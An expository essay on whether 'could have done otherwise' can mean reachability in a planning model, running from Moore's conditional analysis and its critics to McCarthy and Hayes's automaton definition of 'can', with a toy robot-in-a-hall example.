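# "Could have done otherwise" as reachability: the reduction, the charge of circularity, and how agents reason about their own alternatives

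## The question and the terms it needs

"She could have done otherwise" means that an act she did not perform was open to her when she chose. This is puzzling under determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. If determinism is true, nothing except what she did was ever going to happen, so it is unclear in what sense another act was open to her. Debates about free will and blame depend on the answer. So does our understanding of how agents decide, since any agent that chooses by comparing acts, whether a person or a chess program, considers several acts and performs only one.

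One proposed answer draws on planning programs, which mark a situation as reachable when they have a route to it. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed that "I could have done otherwise" reports a mark of this kind, so it can be true in a deterministic world. Critics replied that "reachable" only means "possible to reach", which would leave possibility as obscure as before.

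### A program with one output

The puzzle is easiest to see in a program that works out what each of several acts would lead to, scores the results, and returns the act with the highest score. Given the same input, it always returns the same act. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"*, an online essay, asks in what sense the program could have chosen another act if it will deterministically return this one. The computer scientist John McCarthy expressed the same puzzle in the motto of a paper on free will for robots, "I can, but I won't". He thought that useful robots would need some form of free will (McCarthy 2000).

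The program needs to make the comparison because, as Yudkowsky points out, nobody can write a decision program that works by directly returning the only act it will ever return. A programmer could afterwards replace the program with one line that prints the answer, but somebody would have had to make the comparison first to know which line to write. The program has to suppose each act in turn, and until it has finished, it contains no record of which supposition is true.

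All the other suppositions are counterfactuals: statements of what would be the case if something that is not so were so. They differ from ordinary "if" statements about what is in fact the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the difference with a well-known pair. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows. (Philosophers often use "counterfactual" more loosely, for any "if it were" sentence, even one whose "if" clause turns out true. The narrower use is the one that matters for acts not taken.)

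The supposition is stranger still for a fixed program, because the program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. "If this program returned *left*" may therefore describe something as impossible as 7 being even. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a decision theory for agents that are part of the world they reason about will need counterpossibles.

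### What determinism does and does not claim

*Causal Determinism*, Carl Hoefer's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the world as deterministic if its state at one time and the laws of nature together logically entail its state at every later time. This definition requires the world to have a well-defined state at each time and the laws to hold everywhere and always. The entailment is between states of the whole world. In Hoefer's example, the state of the world in 1900 entails that Ted fetches a beer during the football, but only by entailing the entire physical state of affairs at that later moment.

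Determinism is distinct from both fatalism and predictability. Fatalism is the view that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Determinism does not imply this. The program above returns its act because of the scores it computed, and with other scores it would have returned a different act. Determinism does not imply predictability either. Hoefer reports mathematical results showing that no intelligence inside a world like ours, finite or infinite, could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future. A deterministic agent can therefore be unable to predict its own choice.

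The puzzle about the program arises even if the world as a whole is not deterministic. Many physical events might happen by chance, but the program will still return the same act for the same input as long as the hardware works.

### Three senses of "could"

"Could" does several jobs in English, and a good deal of the argument about determinism comes from sliding between them.

In the physical sense, something could happen if it is consistent with the laws of nature. A table with three apples on it could have had a fourth, but nobody could build a perpetual motion machine. A stricter version also requires consistency with the actual past. If determinism is true, only what actually happens passes this stricter test. Someone who takes "she could have stayed" in the strict sense is therefore right to think that determinism makes it false.

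In the epistemic sense, something could be so if it is compatible with what a given person knows. When a tossed coin has landed but is still covered by a hand, anyone who has not looked can correctly say "it could be heads." The statement depends on the speaker's information, so someone who has peeked and seen tails can truthfully deny it.

The third sense is ability, which requires more than bare possibility. The *Counterfactuals* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts taking a break now to make tea, which you could do, with teleporting to Jupiter, which may be possible in some theoretical sense but which nobody is able to do. The encyclopedia's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general from specific ability with the example of a trained tennis player. She has the general ability to serve even when she is miles from any court and has no racket. If she is standing at the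 line with a ball and racket, she also has the specific ability, so serving is one of her options. "She could have done otherwise", said of a particular choice, normally concerns specific ability.

The epistemic sense and the ability sense are particularly easy to confuse because both usually apply to a person who is still deciding. She does not yet know which act she will choose, and she is able to perform any of them. Yudkowsky separates the two senses with the example of a heart attack. Someone who says that she could have one at any moment is describing a risk. If she said that she could have one whenever she liked, she would be claiming an ability that people do not have.

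Philosophers still dispute whether ability is a restricted kind of possibility. The obvious template, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, is that a person is able to do something if and only if she does it in some possible world that meets a further condition. Anthony Kenny objected in 1975 with the example of a pack of cards. A person asked for a card that is either red or black can supply one, but he cannot supply a red card on request, or a black one. Yet any world in which he picks a red-or-black card is a world in which he picks a red one or a black one, so the template gives him at least one of the abilities he lacks. Defenders have replied by requiring success across a set of worlds instead of in one. Kenny's example is also a problem for reachability.

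### Reachability

A planning program works on a model of a system. *Problem Formulation* (LaValle, 2020), part of an online textbook on planning, gives the standard form of the model, though the letters here differ from those in the text. The model has a state space, which is the set of states the system can be in, a starting state, and one or more goal states. Each state *s* has a list of acts, and the transition function T gives the state T(*s*, *a*) that follows when an act *a* on that list is taken in *s*. The listed acts are primitive actions, which means the planner takes them as available and does not derive them from anything else.

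This picture is heavily simplified. In the basic version, only the planner's acts change anything, each act has exactly one result, and the planner always has a record of the current state. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic State-Transition Systems*, recommend such models because they are relatively easy to build and use.

The reachable states can then be defined in rounds:

- R(0) = {start}
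- R(*n*+1) = R(*n*) together with every T(*s*, *a*), for *s* in R(*n*) and *a* among the acts listed at *s*
- the reachable set R = the union of all the R(*n*)

A state belongs to R(*n*) exactly when some sequence of at most *n* listed acts leads to it from the start. It follows that if B is reachable from A, and C from B, then C is reachable from A. If the state space is finite, some round eventually adds no new states. No later round can add any either, so the computation stops. *Reachability and Completeness* gives the corresponding definition for continuous motion, where the reachable set contains every state that some permitted trajectory from the start passes through.

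A program can carry out this computation while the system it models stays still. In LaValle's *General Forward Search* (2020), the program "visits" a state by writing down a description of it, and keeps a queue of visited states whose successors it may not have visited yet. It takes a state from the queue, applies T to it with each listed act, and adds any result it has not already visited. Once it has visited all of a state's successors, that state is "dead" and the program drops it.

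The definition refers only to the model, so the union of the R(*n*) does not depend on which program searches the model or how. This answers a worry that a commenter raised under Yudkowsky's essay. Clever search programs skip most of the state space, so if "possible" meant "examined by the search", a slow exhaustive program would have more options than a fast one. Yudkowsky's wording is open to this objection because he speaks of the states that a planner knows how to reach. LaValle's *Searching for Feasible Plans* (2020) requires a systematic search to visit every state in the union if it runs to the end on a finite model.

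A state can be in the state space without being reachable, and the reachable states can be a very small fraction of the total. *Exploring and Searching the State Space* (2018), a set of course slides from Linköping University, describes a toy problem with 497,664 states, of which 866 are reachable. The slides also describe a state space with two disconnected halves, one where the planner owns a helicopter and one where it doesn't. The model has no action for buying or losing a helicopter, so a planner that starts in either half stays there.

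Kenny's card example shows that a state can be reachable even when the agent lacks the ability to bring it about. Suppose the state includes the order of the pack, the listed acts include "take the seventh card", and the seventh card is red. Then holding a red card is a reachable state, but a person who sees only the backs of the cards cannot produce a red one on request. Reachability matches ability only if the agent knows the relevant facts about the state and the transitions, and the simple planning model assumes this knowledge.

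### A robot in a hall

A robot stands in a hall. The act "left" leads to the kitchen and "right" leads to the store. From the kitchen, "forward" leads to the yard. There is also a cellar, but no door leads to it. The model has five states and three listed moves, and the rounds go like this:

| Round | New states | Reachable so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R(0) | hall | hall |
| R(1) | kitchen, store | hall, kitchen, store |
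| R(2) | yard | hall, kitchen, store, yard |
| R(3) | none | hall, kitchen, store, yard |

The cellar never appears. Suppose the store is worth 10, the yard 4 and the other rooms nothing. The robot runs a fixed program that computes the reachable set, picks the most valuable state in it and takes the route there. The program always returns "right". It has to mark the kitchen as reachable to find the yard and compare it with the store, even though the robot never enters the kitchen.

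Whether the robot could have gone left depends on the sense of "could". In the strict physical sense it could not, because with that program, those values and working hardware, only "right" was going to happen. In the epistemic sense the answer depends on whose information we consider. An engineer who has read the code and the values can rule out "left" in advance, but a visitor watching the robot cannot. In the ability sense the natural answer is yes, because the wheels work and the kitchen door is open. The robot has no comparable way to get to the cellar. The reachable set likewise includes the kitchen and excludes the cellar.

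The transition function here is deterministic, with one result for each act in each state. More than one room is reachable only because the model lists more than one act. A larger model, whose states describe the running program as well as the robot's position, would need no list of acts. Each state would lead to a single next state, and the only room that could follow the hall would be the store. The kitchen therefore counts as reachable in a model that leaves out the program and lists acts instead.

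### What a reductive analysis has to do

The claim that "could" means "reachable" is an analysis of a concept. Orilia and Varzi (1998), in *A Note on Analysis and Circular Definitions*, describe an analysis as an assertion that links a given concept to another, typically more precise one. Their example defines a circle as a set of points in one plane, all equidistant from some common point. An analysis is reductive when its terms do not rely on the concept being analyzed. This one is reductive, since a person who had never met the word "circle" could use it to sort shapes.

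An analysis can fail by getting cases wrong, as Kenny's cards may show for some accounts of ability, or by being circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities compares two accounts. The first says that a person has the ability to do something if she *would* do it if she tried. This may be wrong, but it explains ability without mentioning it. The second says that she has the ability if she *could* do it if she tried, which is circular because "could" already expresses the notion of ability.

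Some definitions turn out to be circular only when one of their terms is itself defined. In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what makes it true that a match would have lit if someone had struck it. When we say this, we assume that there was oxygen and that the match was dry, but we can't assume every actual fact, because one of those facts is that the match did not light. Goodman suggested keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with the striking. The natural way to define these was as the facts that would still have held if someone had struck the match, but that is another counterfactual, the kind of statement he was trying to explain.

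Yudkowsky accepted a demanding version of the standard when he challenged his readers to say what it means that someone could have acted differently without using any of nine words, among them "could", "possible", "can", "able" and "alternative". The formal definition of R passes because it mentions only a set, a function, a starting point and lists. But LaValle uses two of these words when he explains the symbols in English, calling the state space the set of all "possible" states and the listed acts those that "could be applied". Perhaps the words are a convenience, and a list in a computer's memory can replace them. But if the only way to decide which acts belong on the robot's list is to ask which ones it can perform, then the computation explains why the yard is reachable and the cellar is not, but assumes that the robot can perform "left" and "right".

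## "Could have" as "would have, if she had chosen", from 1912

Long before there were planning programs, philosophers proposed that an act is open to an agent if she would perform it on choosing to. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of ‘Can’*, trace the idea to David Hume in 1748. G. E. Moore (1912), in *Ethics*, gave it the form that later writers attacked. On this conditional analysis, "she could have done X" means "she would have done X, if she had chosen to." If that is right, we can replace "could" with "would" and "if", and no circularity remains.

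### Moore's proposal

Moore needed an account of "could" for his ethics. On the theory he was examining, an act is right only if its consequences are at least as good as those of anything else the agent could have done. If nobody could ever have done anything else, there would be no alternatives to compare the act with.

He began with a distinction that people draw all the time. He could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning, but he could not have run two miles in five. He did neither, so the difference can't lie in what happened. A cat that spent the afternoon on the ground could have climbed a tree, and a dog could not. Anyone who claims without qualification that only what happened could have happened has to treat the cat and the dog alike.

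Determinists argue that everything has a cause, and that once the cause has occurred, the effect is bound to follow, so nothing else could have happened. Moore accepted that this follows in one sense of "could" but denied that the word has only one sense. When he says that he could have walked the mile, he may mean only that he would have walked it if he had chosen to. That statement is compatible with determinism, because a different choice would have been a different cause, and a determinist should expect a different act to follow from it. The conditional can be true even if he was never going to choose differently.

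The analysis also explains why determinism does not make blame pointless. A man who committed a crime would have avoided it if he had chosen to, but a man who caught a disease might have caught it whatever he had chosen. Even if both events were equally inevitable given their causes, blame and punishment can influence choices, so they can prevent some crimes but not diseases of that kind.

Moore put all this forward tentatively. He saw that "if she had chosen" does not fit a ship that could have steamed at twenty knots, and suggested that there we mean "if the men on board had chosen." (Yudkowsky's essay has a similar clause, "if I wanted".)

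### Austin's missed putt

J. L. Austin (1956), in *Ifs and Cans*, thought that Moore had misunderstood the "if". From "if she runs, she pants" we can infer that if she is not panting, she is not running, but we can't infer that she is panting. From "she can if she chooses" we can infer that she can, but not that if she can't, she doesn't choose to. Austin compared it with "there are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", where the biscuits are there whether you want them or not.

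This is a good objection to reading "could have" as "could have, if she had chosen", but it does not refute the reading "would have, if she had chosen", which Moore treated as interchangeable with it. Someone can think that "she would have succeeded, if she had tried" explains what "could" means without thinking that every "could" sentence has a missing "if" clause. Austin granted that this view had some plausibility, and gave his counterexample in a footnote.

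A golfer misses a very short putt and is annoyed with himself because he could have holed it. He did try, and he missed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. He means that he could have holed it in the conditions exactly as they were, not that he would have holed it in better ones. Further attempts may support his claim. If he is right, he was able to hole the putt even though the conditional is false.

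The obvious reply is that something must have caused the miss, and that this cause made the golfer unable to hole that putt. Austin thought this reply came from a modern belief that everything has an explanation. According to the older beliefs behind the word "can", an ability sometimes just fails to produce success. Later successes are good evidence that the golfer has the general ability to hole short putts, but weaker evidence that he had the specific ability to hole this one, with that exact swing. If he is claiming only the general ability, the analysis needs only a small change, to say that he would succeed in most attempts of this kind. Austin insisted on the specific claim, and a determinist can reasonably doubt that it was true.

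Austin found a different mistake in an analysis by his colleague Nowell-Smith. On that analysis, "Smith could have read *Emma* last night" means that he would have read it if there had been a copy, if he had not been struck blind, and if he had wanted to read it more than to do anything else. But this describes someone who had no copy and could not see, and who therefore could not have read it. For Smith to have been able to read the book, there must actually have been a copy. Austin called the sense of "can" that requires both ability and opportunity the "all-in" sense. An analysis of that sense may suppose a different choice, but it has to keep the actual circumstances. It is harder to say which facts about the agent's own mind belong to those circumstances.

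### The red candy

Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, compared two statements about a man who has shot someone:

- (a) He could have done otherwise.
- (b) If he had chosen to do otherwise, he would have done otherwise.

Moore's analysis makes these equivalent. Chisholm replied that (b) can be true when (a) is false. Suppose the man could not have chosen to hold his fire. It may still be true that he would have held it if he had so chosen, but this is no use to him. To get from (b) to (a) we need a further statement:

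- (c) He could have chosen to do otherwise.

Keith Lehrer supplied a sharper case in 1968, which Sekatskaya and Schurz quote. Someone offers a woman a bowl of candy that includes small red sugar balls (in Lehrer's version the person is himself). She has a pathological aversion to red candy, so she does not choose one. The objection then goes as follows:

1. If she had chosen to take a red candy, she would have taken one. The bowl is within reach and her hand works.
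2. Because of the phobia, she is unable to choose to take one.
3. Since she is unable to choose it, she is unable to take it.
4. So the conditional is true and the ability is absent.

In the candy case, the conditional is true but the person lacks the ability, which is the reverse of what Austin's golfer was supposed to show. This is a more serious problem for the analysis, because it can't be solved by making the conditional less strict, which is the repair for the putt.

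For step 1 to be true, the phobia must prevent the woman's choice without blocking the movement that would follow it. If it also froze her hand after she had chosen, she would not have taken the candy even if she had chosen to, and Moore's analysis would correctly count her as unable. In a related debate, Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Black, who stands ready to make another man, Jones, act as Black wishes, but never has to. Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, separates two ways in which Black might work. He might wait until Jones begins to make the wrong choice and then stop him, or he might react to an earlier sign, such as a blush, so that Jones never begins. A phobia might likewise cut off a choice that has begun, or keep it from beginning. In both cases the woman never completes the choice, which is enough for Lehrer's objection.

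It is natural to repair the analysis by adding (c), so that she could have taken the candy if she would have taken it on choosing to *and* could have chosen to. But "could" is the word under analysis. Analyzing it again in the same way gives a regress. Write C(X) for "she chooses X":

- She can do X = if C(X), she would do X; and she can do C(X).
- She can do C(X) = if C(C(X)), she would do C(X); and she can do C(C(X)).
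- And so on.

Each line replaces one "can" with another. If we stop at some line and drop the last "can", we can describe a phobia that blocks the choice at exactly that level, and the counterexample returns. Goodman's account of the match had much the same problem, because defining "cotenable" required another counterfactual.

Moore anticipated the question. He answered that people often would have chosen differently if they had chosen to make that choice, since a person can make an effort to bring herself to choose something. This answer is the second line of the regress. He added that hardly anyone knows for certain in advance what she will choose, so a different choice is possible for all she knows, which is the epistemic sense of "could". But a woman who has not yet discovered her phobia may think that she might well take a red candy and still be unable to. Moore ended his chapter in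 doubt about whether free will requires some further sense of "can", saying that he could find no conclusive argument either way.

Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, reports that Bruce Aune accused Lehrer of begging the question and thought that objections of this type rely on ambiguities in "can" and "possible". The accusation has some merit. If "can" means "would, if she chose", then the woman can take the candy, and calling her unable assumes that Moore was wrong. But an analysis of an ordinary word has to fit how people use the word in clear cases. If the phobia really does prevent her from choosing red candy, most people would say, without any theory of "can", that she can't take it.

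### Van Inwagen's consequence argument

The candy case does not show that determinism takes away anyone's ability to do otherwise, since most people who decline a candy have no phobia. Peter van Inwagen argued for that conclusion directly in 1975. His example is a judge who could prevent an execution by raising his hand, and who keeps it down. Let P0 be a complete description of the world at some moment in the distant past, L the laws of nature, and P a complete description of the world at the moment when the judge's hand stays down. Rummens, in *The counterfactual structure of the consequence argument*, sets out seven steps, in substance these:

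1. If determinism is true, P0 and L together entail P.
2. If the judge had raised his hand, P would have been false.
3. Given step 2, if he could have raised his hand, he could have rendered P false.
4. If he could have rendered P false, and P0 and L together entail P, he could have rendered "P0 and L" false.
5. If he could have rendered "P0 and L" false, he could have rendered L false.
6. He could not have rendered L false.
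7. So if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

Step 5 is based on the idea that nobody can do anything about the distant past, so only the laws are left for him to falsify.

Watson notes that someone who accepts Moore's analysis will reject step 4. If the judge had chosen to raise his hand, it would have gone up, but if he had chosen to falsify the laws or the distant past, he would have failed. So on Moore's analysis he could have rendered P false but not "P0 and L". Anyone who finds step 4 obvious will take this as another reason to give up Moore's analysis.

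Van Inwagen published a more formal version in 1983, which Sekatskaya and Schurz reproduce. It uses an operator N, where N*p* means that *p* is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*. Rule Alpha lets us infer N*p* if *p* is a necessary truth. Rule Beta lets us infer N*q* from N*p* and N(if *p* then *q*). Determinism makes it a necessary truth that if P0, then if L then P, so by Alpha nobody has a choice about it. Nobody has a choice about P0, so by Beta nobody has a choice about "if L then P". Nobody has a choice about L, so by Beta again nobody has a choice about P.

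Rule Beta turned out to be faulty. In 1996 McKay and Johnson showed that Alpha and Beta together imply that if nobody has a choice about *p* and nobody has a choice about *q*, then nobody has a choice about "*p* and *q*". Suppose a fair coin is on the table and nobody tosses it. Nobody has a choice about whether it fails to land heads, because nobody can make it land heads, and the same goes for tails. But somebody does have a choice about whether it lands neither heads nor tails, because she could toss it. Van Inwagen conceded the point and redefined N to avoid it. Sekatskaya and Schurz don't think compatibilists, who hold that determinism is compatible with free will, should rest their case on the faults of Beta, since a sound replacement may turn up. They reject a premise instead.

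### Lewis's reply

David Lewis, who was a compatibilist, replied to the 1975 argument in 1981. He distinguished two abilities that are easy to run together:

- being able to break a law of nature;
- being able to do something such that, if one did it, a law would have been broken.

A judge who could throw a stone faster than light would be able to break a law of nature, because his act or its effects would violate one. Nobody has that ability. Lewis claimed only that the judge is able to raise his hand, and that if he had raised it, some small event beforehand, which Lewis called a "divergence miracle", would have violated the actual laws. The judge would not have caused that event. History would have run as it actually did until shortly before the decision, then gone slightly differently and led to a raised hand.

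"Render false" therefore has a strong sense, in which the person's act causes the statement to be false, and a weak sense, in which he acts in a world where the statement is false. According to Rummens, Lewis held that step 5 fails in the strong sense and step 6 fails in the weak sense, so neither sense makes the whole argument work. The untossed coin shows the problem with step 5, because a person who tosses it can falsify "it doesn't land heads and it doesn't land tails" but can't falsify either half at will. Van Inwagen thought step 5 was safe in his own argument, where one half concerns only the distant past.

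Van Inwagen later objected that even the weaker ability is incredible, because an ordinary person who had it would have the power to perform miracles. In 2003 Helen Beebee objected more precisely that nothing in Lewis's account guarantees that the miracle comes before the act. If the judge's raising his hand itself violated the laws, he would have the strong ability after all.

Rummens prefers an older reply, which Jan Narveson gave in 1977. If the judge had raised his hand, this would show that P0 or L had been false all along. It would not follow that the judge had rendered either of them false, so the argument already fails at step 4. Those who think that determinism rules out free will can respond by requiring that an agent can do only what is consistent with the actual past and the actual laws. John Martin Fischer argues from principles of this kind, and with them the conclusion follows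 almost at once. But they build the strict physical sense of "could" into the premises, and a compatibilist has no reason to accept them. Rummens calls the result a stalemate, which seems fair. (Christian List later looked for a way around it, by treating what an agent can do as a matter of possibility at the level of the agent and not of physics.)

Lewis's reply does not explain what the judge's ability consists in. Suppose the woman with the phobia sits beside a woman who simply prefers green candy. In a deterministic world, if either had taken a red one, the past or the laws would have been different. Only the second woman could have taken a red one, but we cannot use Lewis's distinction to tell her apart from the first.

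### Abilities as dispositions

A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because its structure would make it break if it were struck. Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara proposed that abilities are dispositions of this kind, with the agent's own trying in place of the blow. Sekatskaya and Schurz quote the definition that Vihvelin gave in 2013. Slightly simplified, a person has the "narrow" ability to do R if she has some intrinsic property B such that, if she were in a test case, tried to do R and kept B for long enough, then in a suitable proportion of such cases her trying and B would together cause her to do R. (They need only be the complete cause as far as facts about her are concerned. A swimmer also needs water.)

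The words "a suitable proportion" allow for Austin's golfer, who can miss one short putt and still have the ability, but they don't solve the problem of the phobia. If the woman tried to take a red candy, her nerves and muscles would very probably cause her to take one, so she counts as able to. Randolph Clarke raised a similar problem in 2009. Bob has formed an intention to wave to Cathy, but a momentary glitch in his brain makes it impossible for him even to try. He would have waved if he had managed to try, so he has the disposition, but it seems wrong to say he was able to wave.

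Vihvelin's account is of *narrow* ability, so a defender might answer that the woman with the phobia keeps her narrow ability and lacks something else. A swimmer miles from any water also keeps her narrow ability but lacks an opportunity. The woman with the phobia, however, has the opportunity, since the bowl is in front of her.

A defender could go further and say that the phobia removes another disposition, such as the disposition to choose a red candy when there is a good reason to. This may well be correct, and it doesn't use the word "can". But a reason triggers this disposition, whereas the agent's trying triggered the earlier one. The account would then need a theory of how choices respond to reasons, which an analysis in terms of trying was supposed to make unnecessary.

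### A world with a different past

Sekatskaya and Schurz build the agent's psychology into the analysis from the start. Their central idea is a "personality frame", which includes a person's reasoning abilities, skills, stable character traits and most deeply held desires. It also includes her second-order desires, which are desires about which of her ordinary, first-order desires should move her to act. In their version for a deterministic world, she could have done otherwise if she does otherwise in some possible world that meets these conditions:

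- The laws are the same as in the actual world.
- The past is different at every earlier time.
- Her personality frame is the same and does not change just before the act.
- Some of her first-order desires are different, in ways that fit her frame.
- The outside facts that were causally relevant to her actual act are the same.

The past has to be different because, under deterministic laws, two worlds that differ now must have differed at every earlier time. Philosophers call this way of evaluating a counterfactual "backtracking". If she had wanted a red candy, something long ago would have been different and would have led to that desire, so she does not have to cause any change in the past. Sekatskaya and Schurz also give a version for worlds that are not deterministic and one that allows a local miracle, as Lewis does. They require the miracle to happen before the act, which answers Beebee's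 objection.

The account gives the right answer about the candy. It treats the phobia as part of the woman's frame, so she has it in every world that counts, and in none of those worlds does she choose the red candy. A world where a loud noise makes her forget her fear doesn't count, because the relevant outside facts are different there. For the woman who prefers green, the preference is not part of the frame, so in some world that counts she wants red and takes it.

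Other verdicts are less convincing. When a robber demands Jones's wallet at gunpoint, Sekatskaya and Schurz conclude that Jones is not free to refuse, since his desire to stay alive is part of his frame. But he hands over the wallet because he has compared the two outcomes and sensibly prefers to live, whereas the woman with the phobia cannot make any such choice. The account classes both as unable to do otherwise. It has a similar problem with Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I cannot do otherwise." If his convictions were part of his frame, he could not have recanted, yet many people would call his stand free. Sekatskaya and Schurz consider also counting acts that follow directly from the frame as free, but they leave the question open.

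The account may also be circular. The phobia belongs in the frame because it is irresistible, which means that a person *cannot* resist it. Similarly, a new desire fits the frame only if she "can draw" no consequences of acting on it that conflict with the frame. Sekatskaya and Schurz define ability separately, in terms of intrinsic properties and causes, which may remove the circularity for her skills and her reasoning. They treat which impulses are irresistible as an empirical question. But to answer it, a psychologist would need a test for irresistibility that did not rely on already knowing what people can resist.

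The robot in the hall suggests what such a test might look like. It returns "right" because the store is worth 10 and the yard 4. If the yard, which lies beyond the kitchen, were worth 12, the same program would return "left". A second robot has a faulty program that deletes "left" from the list of acts before comparing them, so it returns "right" whatever the rooms are worth. Moore's conditional doesn't distinguish the two robots, because for both, if the program returned "left", the wheels would carry the robot into the kitchen. A tester can distinguish them by changing the values while keeping the program fixed, and this test uses only the word "would". Sekatskaya and Schurz don't count simple robots as free, but a tester could apply the same test to the woman by asking whether she would take the red candy if she had more and more to gain from it.

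The robots' programmer has already separated their values from their program. Nobody has done this for the woman, and the result of her test depends on what the tester may offer her. Suppose she would not take a red candy for any sum of money but would take one to save her child's life. Her fear counts as irresistible if the tester may offer only money, but not if he may also offer to save her child.

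## Definitions of "can" taken from planning programs, 1969 to 2008

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, defined "can" using boundaries that a programmer can point to, such as the one between a robot's program and its wheels. They wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, from the facts in its memory, that some course of action would achieve its goal. Such a proof needs premises about what the program can do. This made free will a design problem for them, because the program must be able to show that it has several alternatives, in an exact sense of "can", without denying that it is a deterministic machine.

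### Cutting the output lines

McCarthy and Hayes treat the world as a set of connected automata, which are machines with a finite number of states. At each discrete time step, every automaton sends signals to others along fixed lines, and these signals depend only on its current state. Its next state depends on that state and on the signals it receives. If no signals come in from outside the system, the starting states determine everything that happens afterwards.

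To find out what one automaton *p* can achieve, we disconnect its output lines from it and treat them as free inputs to everything else. The definition is then:

- can(*p*, π, *s*) is true if some sequence of signals on those lines, starting from the situation *s*, eventually puts the system into a state that satisfies the condition π.

The condition might be "the box is under the bananas". The definition leaves out whatever inside *p* would have determined which signals to send.

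Their example has three automata, all starting in state 0:

- Automaton 1 moves up by one state at every step. It sends 2 while it is in state 0 and sends 1 afterwards.
- Automaton 2 adds to its state the signal from automaton 1 and twice the signal from automaton 3.
- Automaton 3 stays in state 0 and sends 0.

If we leave the system alone, automaton 1 sends 2 at the start, so automaton 2 goes straight from state 0 to state 2, keeps rising, and is never in state 1. But automaton 1 *can* put it in state 1, because if we cut automaton 1's line and send 1 along it at the start, automaton 2 goes to state 1. Automaton 3 cannot put it there, because when we cut automaton 3's line, automaton 1 is still connected, and automaton 1's first signal takes automaton 2 past state 1 whatever we send. McCarthy (2000) retells the example and adds that automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1 "but won't".

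The answer for automaton 3 depends on which signals its line may carry. McCarthy uses natural numbers. If automaton 3 could also send −1, it could keep automaton 2 at 0 on the first step. It could then send 0, and automaton 1's next signal would bring automaton 2 to state 1. So the definition needs a list of permitted signals for each line, just as a planner needs a list of acts.

In planning terms, cutting the lines turns a system with only one future into a system with acts, and "can" then means that a suitable state is reachable. The larger model of the robot in the hall, whose states describe the running program, had no list of acts, so the robot could only go from the hall to the store. Cutting the line from the program to the wheels turns the signals on that line into acts. So the robot can reach the kitchen and the yard but not the cellar, although it always goes to the store when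 its program is connected.

The definition also covers "could have", since *s* may be a past situation. After the program has returned "right", it is still true that the robot could have gone to the kitchen. McCarthy and Hayes handle some counterfactuals in the same way. To assess "if I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit", we imagine that the nerves leading from the speaker's head are cut, supply the signals for striking a match, and let everything else proceed as it normally would. Whether the match lights then depends on facts such as whether it was wet. Goodman had asked which facts to keep when assessing a counterfactual. For sentences about a person's own acts, the answer here is every fact about that moment except what the nerves were carrying. The drawback is that, in the imagined history, the nerves carry signals that the brain did not send, which is much like Lewis's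 small miracle. McCarthy and Hayes thought that a program would need such sentences to learn from its mistakes, by working out what would have succeeded and changing its procedures accordingly.

### Where to make the break

On this definition, what an automaton can do depends on its place in the system, not on its internal workings. If we replace the robot's program with any other, even the faulty one that deletes "left" before comparing the acts, the robot still counts as able to reach the same rooms. The definition therefore fails to distinguish the two robots, for the same reason Moore's conditional did: it covers what would happen if the signal were sent, regardless of whether the program could ever come to send it.

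McCarthy and Hayes admitted that this was counterintuitive. They suggested treating a person as several automata in a row and making the break at different points:

- **At the joints.** We can now ask whether he can fit through a certain hole. But he also counts as able to jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would take him over it.
- **At the nerves that lead to the muscles.** The weakness of his muscles now counts, so he can't jump over the building. He can ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright.
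- **At an "organ of will".** This imagined part makes decisions and passes them to the main part of the brain, which holds his knowledge and tries to carry them out. He now can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it.

McCarthy later conceded that an organ of will cannot be defined precisely and probably corresponds to no particular part of the brain, but he thought it might still be a useful approximation. Even this break does not explain "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings". If we kept moving the break inward, we would end with a sense of "can" in which people can do only what they actually do, and nobody needs a word for that. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that no single notion of "can" is best; people use several, sometimes in the same sentence.

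Under all three versions, the woman with the phobia can take a red candy, because her phobia prevents the decision and each break comes after the decision. For her to count as unable, the break would have to come earlier, on the lines that carry signals about what she stands to gain into her decision-making. Varying those signals is equivalent to offering her larger and larger rewards, as in the test described earlier. But that test identifies what can influence her decision, and the definition of "can" was meant to identify the effects her decision can have.

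Answers about what an automaton can do also depend on how we divide the world into automata. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One sees several interacting people. The other treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another, and so gets different answers. McCarthy and Hayes thought the first Martian was objectively right, because each head interacts more with its own body than with the other heads. When the meeting ends, the heads stop interacting with one another but not with their bodies.

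They supported this with a counting argument, though they did not work out the numbers. Very few automata can be split into two parts that exchange only a few kinds of signal, so an automaton that splits neatly in one way is very unlikely to split neatly in another. If the argument is sound, it supports the usual division into people and things, but it doesn't settle which of the three breaks to make inside a person.

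### The safe and the telephone book

So far the automaton needs no information about its surroundings. McCarthy and Hayes noticed a complication when signals arrive from outside the system. Suppose a visitor sets a switch that determines whether "left" or "right" leads to the kitchen, and the robot has a camera pointed at the switch. No fixed sequence of signals gets the robot to the kitchen for both settings, but some program in the robot's place would get there every time if its signals could depend on what the camera shows. McCarthy and Hayes defined one version of "can" for fixed sequences and another for signals that depend on input, and in 1969 they did not know which was preferable.

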